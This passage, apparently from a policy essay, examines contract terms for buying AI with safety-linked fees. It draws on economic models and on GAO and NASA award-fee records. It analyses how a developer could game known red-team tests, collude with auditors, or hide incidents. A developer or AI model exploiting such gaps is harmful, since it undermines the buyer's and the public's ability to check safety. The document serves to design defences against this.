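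In one model, a contractor does two tasks and knows which is cheaper for it. The buyer doesn't know this, and wants a balance of both. If the contract states fixed rates for the two tasks, at least one type of contractor will neglect a task completely, even if the buyer offers a menu of contracts. The buyer can instead write two fee formulas, each favouring a different task, and promise to choose between them at random after the work is done. A contractor who dislikes risk will then do some of both tasks to reduce its risk from the random choice.

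The insurance motive comes from risk, which the buyer has to pay the contractor to bear. Ederer and colleagues show that a contract with known rates can always get the same total effort with a smaller payment for risk, so uncertain rates are worthwhile only if the better balance of effort is worth more to the buyer than the extra payment. They prove that uncertain rates aren't worthwhile if the contractor has no private knowledge of its costs or is too tolerant of risk, or if the buyer doesn't need much balance.

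A big laboratory's tolerance for risk is a serious obstacle to reducing distortion by choosing the test at random. Suppose the contract will pay $2 million per point on one of two tests, to be chosen by a coin toss. To a developer that cares only about its average fee, this is the same as $1 million per point on each test. It will put its effort wherever points are easiest to gain, as it would without the coin toss.

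Secret questions are more promising than secret weights because they can work even on a developer that doesn't mind risk. In the red-team contract, the fee is $6 million and a general defence costs $5 million. Suppose there are 40 families of attack, each of which costs $200,000 to train against. If the developer knows which family the testers will use, it can earn the fee for $200,000. If the testers pick one at random, training against any one family still costs $200,000 but earns an average of $150,000, so the general defence is the only profitable choice.

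The evidence that hiding a measure reduces gaming is weaker than the evidence that people game measures they can see. Ederer and colleagues describe American law schools that admitted fewer full-time students to improve their test scores in a published ranking, and created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures. These cases show that schools can game a formula they can predict, but not that they would have taught better under a secret one.

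Secrecy also becomes less effective over time because a developer learns from each round of testing, and the case of the guards at Y-12 shows how much a leak can help those being tested. A developer might suspect the buyer of choosing the weights afterwards to save money. The buyer could avoid this by giving the questions and weights to a third party before the work begins.

### An independent supervisor

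Thiele finds that a badly distorted measure strengthens the case for hiring an outside supervisor, but only if the supervisor's evaluation is precise. If it is poor, the finding reverses. The supervisor also needs a sufficient cost advantage over the buyer, because the buyer can't see how hard the supervisor works either, which creates a second incentive problem.

*Biased Supervision* (Delfgaauw and Souverijn, 2014) describes a supervisor who cares too much about one task and pushes the contractor towards it, which has the same effect as a distorted measure. This bias can be useful if the available measure is biased in the opposite direction. For instance, if an attack success rate counts a copyright failure as heavily as a weapons failure, an evaluator who worries mostly about weapons would help offset the distortion.

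When both are biased in the same direction, the buyer can't correct for the supervisor's bias by giving the report a negative weight, as it could with an ordinary measure, because the supervisor would then threaten the contractor with a good report instead of a bad one. Delfgaauw and Souverijn also assume that the supervisor and the contractor don't collude, which a buyer of AI can't safely assume.

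In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI laboratories embed outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes an external auditor but has no legal force. A law such as Illinois's audit law can be harder to abandon than a promise, but compulsory audits won't be independent if the developer can choose a lenient auditor.

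Under any of these arrangements, the risk of distortion depends a lot on who pays the auditor. An AI auditor whom the developer pays and can replace would face the same pressure as the technical services that tested European cars. An auditor that refuses payment, as METR does for its risk assessments, avoids that pressure but still relies on the developer for access. A buyer who wants to base a fee on an audit should therefore choose the auditor, pay it directly and write its access into the developer's contract. One percent of a $200 million contract would provide $2 million for the audit.

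Outside measurement helps all three measures, and probably capability scores most.

### Judgement after the fact

Officials can also decide part of the fee after seeing the work, as in award-fee contracts. They can then use information that no formula captures, such as whether engineers looked hard for a flaw or merely documented a weak search. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) shows that such subjective judgements can offset the distortion in an objective measure.

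The buyer may break its promise to pay a bonus that depends on its own opinion. A court can't enforce such a bonus, so the buyer pays mainly to preserve the relationship. Baker and colleagues explain that the buyer is more tempted to refuse payment if the objective measures are good enough for it to manage without that relationship. But better objective measures can also make the relationship more valuable, and so make the promise more credible.

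American government buyers have had the opposite problem. GAO's 2005 report examined a sample of 93 defence contracts with award or incentive fees. It estimated that the Pentagon had paid about $8 billion in award fees, and that the median contractor had received 90% of what was available. Contractors received 70% or less in only 9% of evaluation periods, and nothing in 1%. About half of the award-fee contracts gave contractors another chance at fees they had failed to earn, worth an estimated $669 million. Four troubled weapons programmes paid their main contractors $1.7 billion:

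| Programme | Rise in development cost | Share of available award fee paid |
|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 41% | 85% |
| F/A-22 fighter | 47% | 91% |
| Joint Strike Fighter | 30% | 100% |
| Space-Based Infrared System High satellites | 99.5% | 74% |

These figures show that the fees hardly distinguished good results from bad ones. They don't prove that the contractors performed badly, because the Pentagon often started programmes with immature technology and unrealistic budgets. Some officials assumed that a contractor should get the full fee unless they could point to a specific failure. The criteria were also often only loosely related to results. On one Navy shipbuilding contract, half of the award fee, or $28 million, depended on management matters such as the contractor's responsiveness and the quality of its proposals.

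Officials believed that the fees had improved performance on 77% of the contracts, but the Pentagon had no data to test this. Formulas did not clearly produce better work, but they did cut fees automatically when contractors overran the target price. Contractors did so, or were expected to, on about half of the 27 incentive-fee contracts in the sample.

Stricter rules for awarding fees can help. The Missile Defense Agency originally paid its Airborne Laser contractor 95% of the available award fee, despite rising costs and delays. When the agency tied the fee to a successful demonstration, the contractor missed the deadline and received none of the $73.6 million on offer. GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2009) estimates that limiting second chances to earn fees in eight programmes would save more than $450 million by late 2010. But it also describes an Energy Department office whose scoring system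 allowed contractors to receive up to 84% of the fee for work that did not meet expectations.

NASA's record is also mixed. *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026), a memorandum from the agency's inspector general (NASA OIG), reports that NASA rated Boeing's work on a rocket stage "unsatisfactory" for the period ending in May 2025. The value of that part of the contract eventually doubled to almost $2 billion. An earlier NASA OIG audit found that officials had inflated Boeing's scores on the same rocket programme and paid it $323 million, 90% of the available fees. According to NASA OIG, cost control typically counted for only a quarter of the evaluation, so large overruns had little effect on the fee.

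There is still a case for using judgement despite this record, but it is narrower. NASA's evaluators correctly criticised Northrop Grumman's schedules for a space station module as unreliable, a problem that a formula based on the company's own dates might have missed. NASA had moved that contract from a fixed price to an award fee because it found a fixed price hard to administer for development work. Officials can evidently see problems, but they seem much less willing to withhold money, perhaps because they have to keep working with the contractor.

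For AI, officials' judgement is useful for assessing the quality of elicitation, the design of safeguards and the handling of incidents. It adds less to the results of a well-run red-team test. A developer would game it by cultivating the officials and presenting its work well, so the people who set the fee should not manage the project or answer for its success. They should start the fee at zero and explain in writing what the developer did to earn each part of it.

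### Choosing a developer for its motives

If a fee can't reward some of the work, the buyer can look for a developer that wants to do it anyway. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) argue in *Misaligned Agents* that the best choice may be someone who cares about the poorly measured goal more than the buyer does.

In their model, a manager divides a fixed budget between two goals and knows more than the employer about where the money will do the most good. The employer ties pay strongly to results on the well-measured goal so that the manager will use that knowledge, but this pulls too much money towards that goal. A manager who favours the other goal corrects the balance, so the employer can keep the strong incentive.

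Suppose the buyer wants to split resources equally between usefulness and safety. The measure of usefulness has a correlation of 0.9 with actual usefulness, the measure of safety has a correlation of only 0.1 with actual safety, and the model's other parameters are set to 1. If the developer shares the buyer's preferences, the best contract leads it to spend an average of 37% on safety. If the developer would have chosen 70% on its own, the best contract leads it to spend 50%, as the buyer wanted. The fee rate on the safety measure is also about a fifth lower in the second contract, which reduces the effect of the measure's faults.

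A developer that shares the buyer's preferences is still the better choice if it has no useful private knowledge, or if both measures are perfect or both worthless. The model also describes managers rather than companies, and a company's convictions can change when its leaders or investors do. Chaigneau and Sahuguet point to firms that advertise environmental goals, hire executives who believe in them and pay little for achieving them. This pattern fits their theory, but others have read the low pay as a sign that the goals are for show.

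The buyer would have to recognise which bidders actually care about safety. Every bidder will claim to, and a bidder can publish safety research or hire well-known researchers to win the contract, then neglect the work. Better evidence is a bidder's record of acting against its own interests for safety, such as delaying a profitable release or disclosing an embarrassing incident before anyone else found it. However, government buyers may not want such a supplier. Anthropic lost business as a result of its dispute with the Pentagon over safeguards.

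Motivation would help most with capability scores and incident counts, where the buyer depends heavily on the developer's willingness to look for bad news.

### Paying for the work itself

The buyer can pay for safety work instead of its results. When harms are rare, the results are either invisible or years away, so the work may be the best thing the buyer can measure. GAO generally discourages paying for effort, and its 2009 report criticised a call-centre contract that rewarded the contractor for keeping enough staff on duty. That advice is sensible for a call centre, where the buyer can count answered calls.

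Elicitation and searching for incidents are two such inputs, though a developer paid per elicitation attempt can run useless ones. For incidents, the buyer could reimburse the cost of searching the logs and have an outside team plant harmless imitation incidents in them. If the developer finds 40 of 50 planted incidents, it is probably detecting about 80% of events like those. If it also finds 12 real ones, the buyer can estimate that about 15 occurred. A fee for each planted incident found would reward detection without rewarding a low count of real incidents. The planted incidents would have to resemble real ones closely and change often, because the developer might learn to recognise them, as guards learned to recognise mock attacks.

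Contracts need different terms to encourage prompt incident reporting. If the buyer pays the developer for each report, it will receive many trivial ones, and if it charges the developer for each report, it will receive too few. A better contract would charge nothing for incidents the developer reports on time and impose a large penalty for hiding one.

The penalty needed to deter a developer from hiding an incident depends on how likely the buyer is to find out. Suppose an incident that becomes known costs the developer $20 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and a hidden incident has a 20% chance of coming out. Hiding it is then profitable unless the penalty exceeds $80 million. If the contract also cut the fee by $10 million for every known incident, the penalty would have to exceed $120 million. Without the fee cut, a penalty of just over $20 million would be enough if outside checks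 raised the chance of discovery to 50%.

The buyer may learn of concealment only after paying. GAO's 2005 report describes a missile contract that let the government take back award fees from earlier periods if it later discovered deficiencies. An AI contract could let the buyer do the same for incidents found late, and hold back part of the fee in case the developer can't or won't repay what it owes.

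A penalty for concealment applies only to what the developer knew. On its own, it would give the developer another reason not to look for problems, so the buyer should combine it with paid searches and keep control of the logs.
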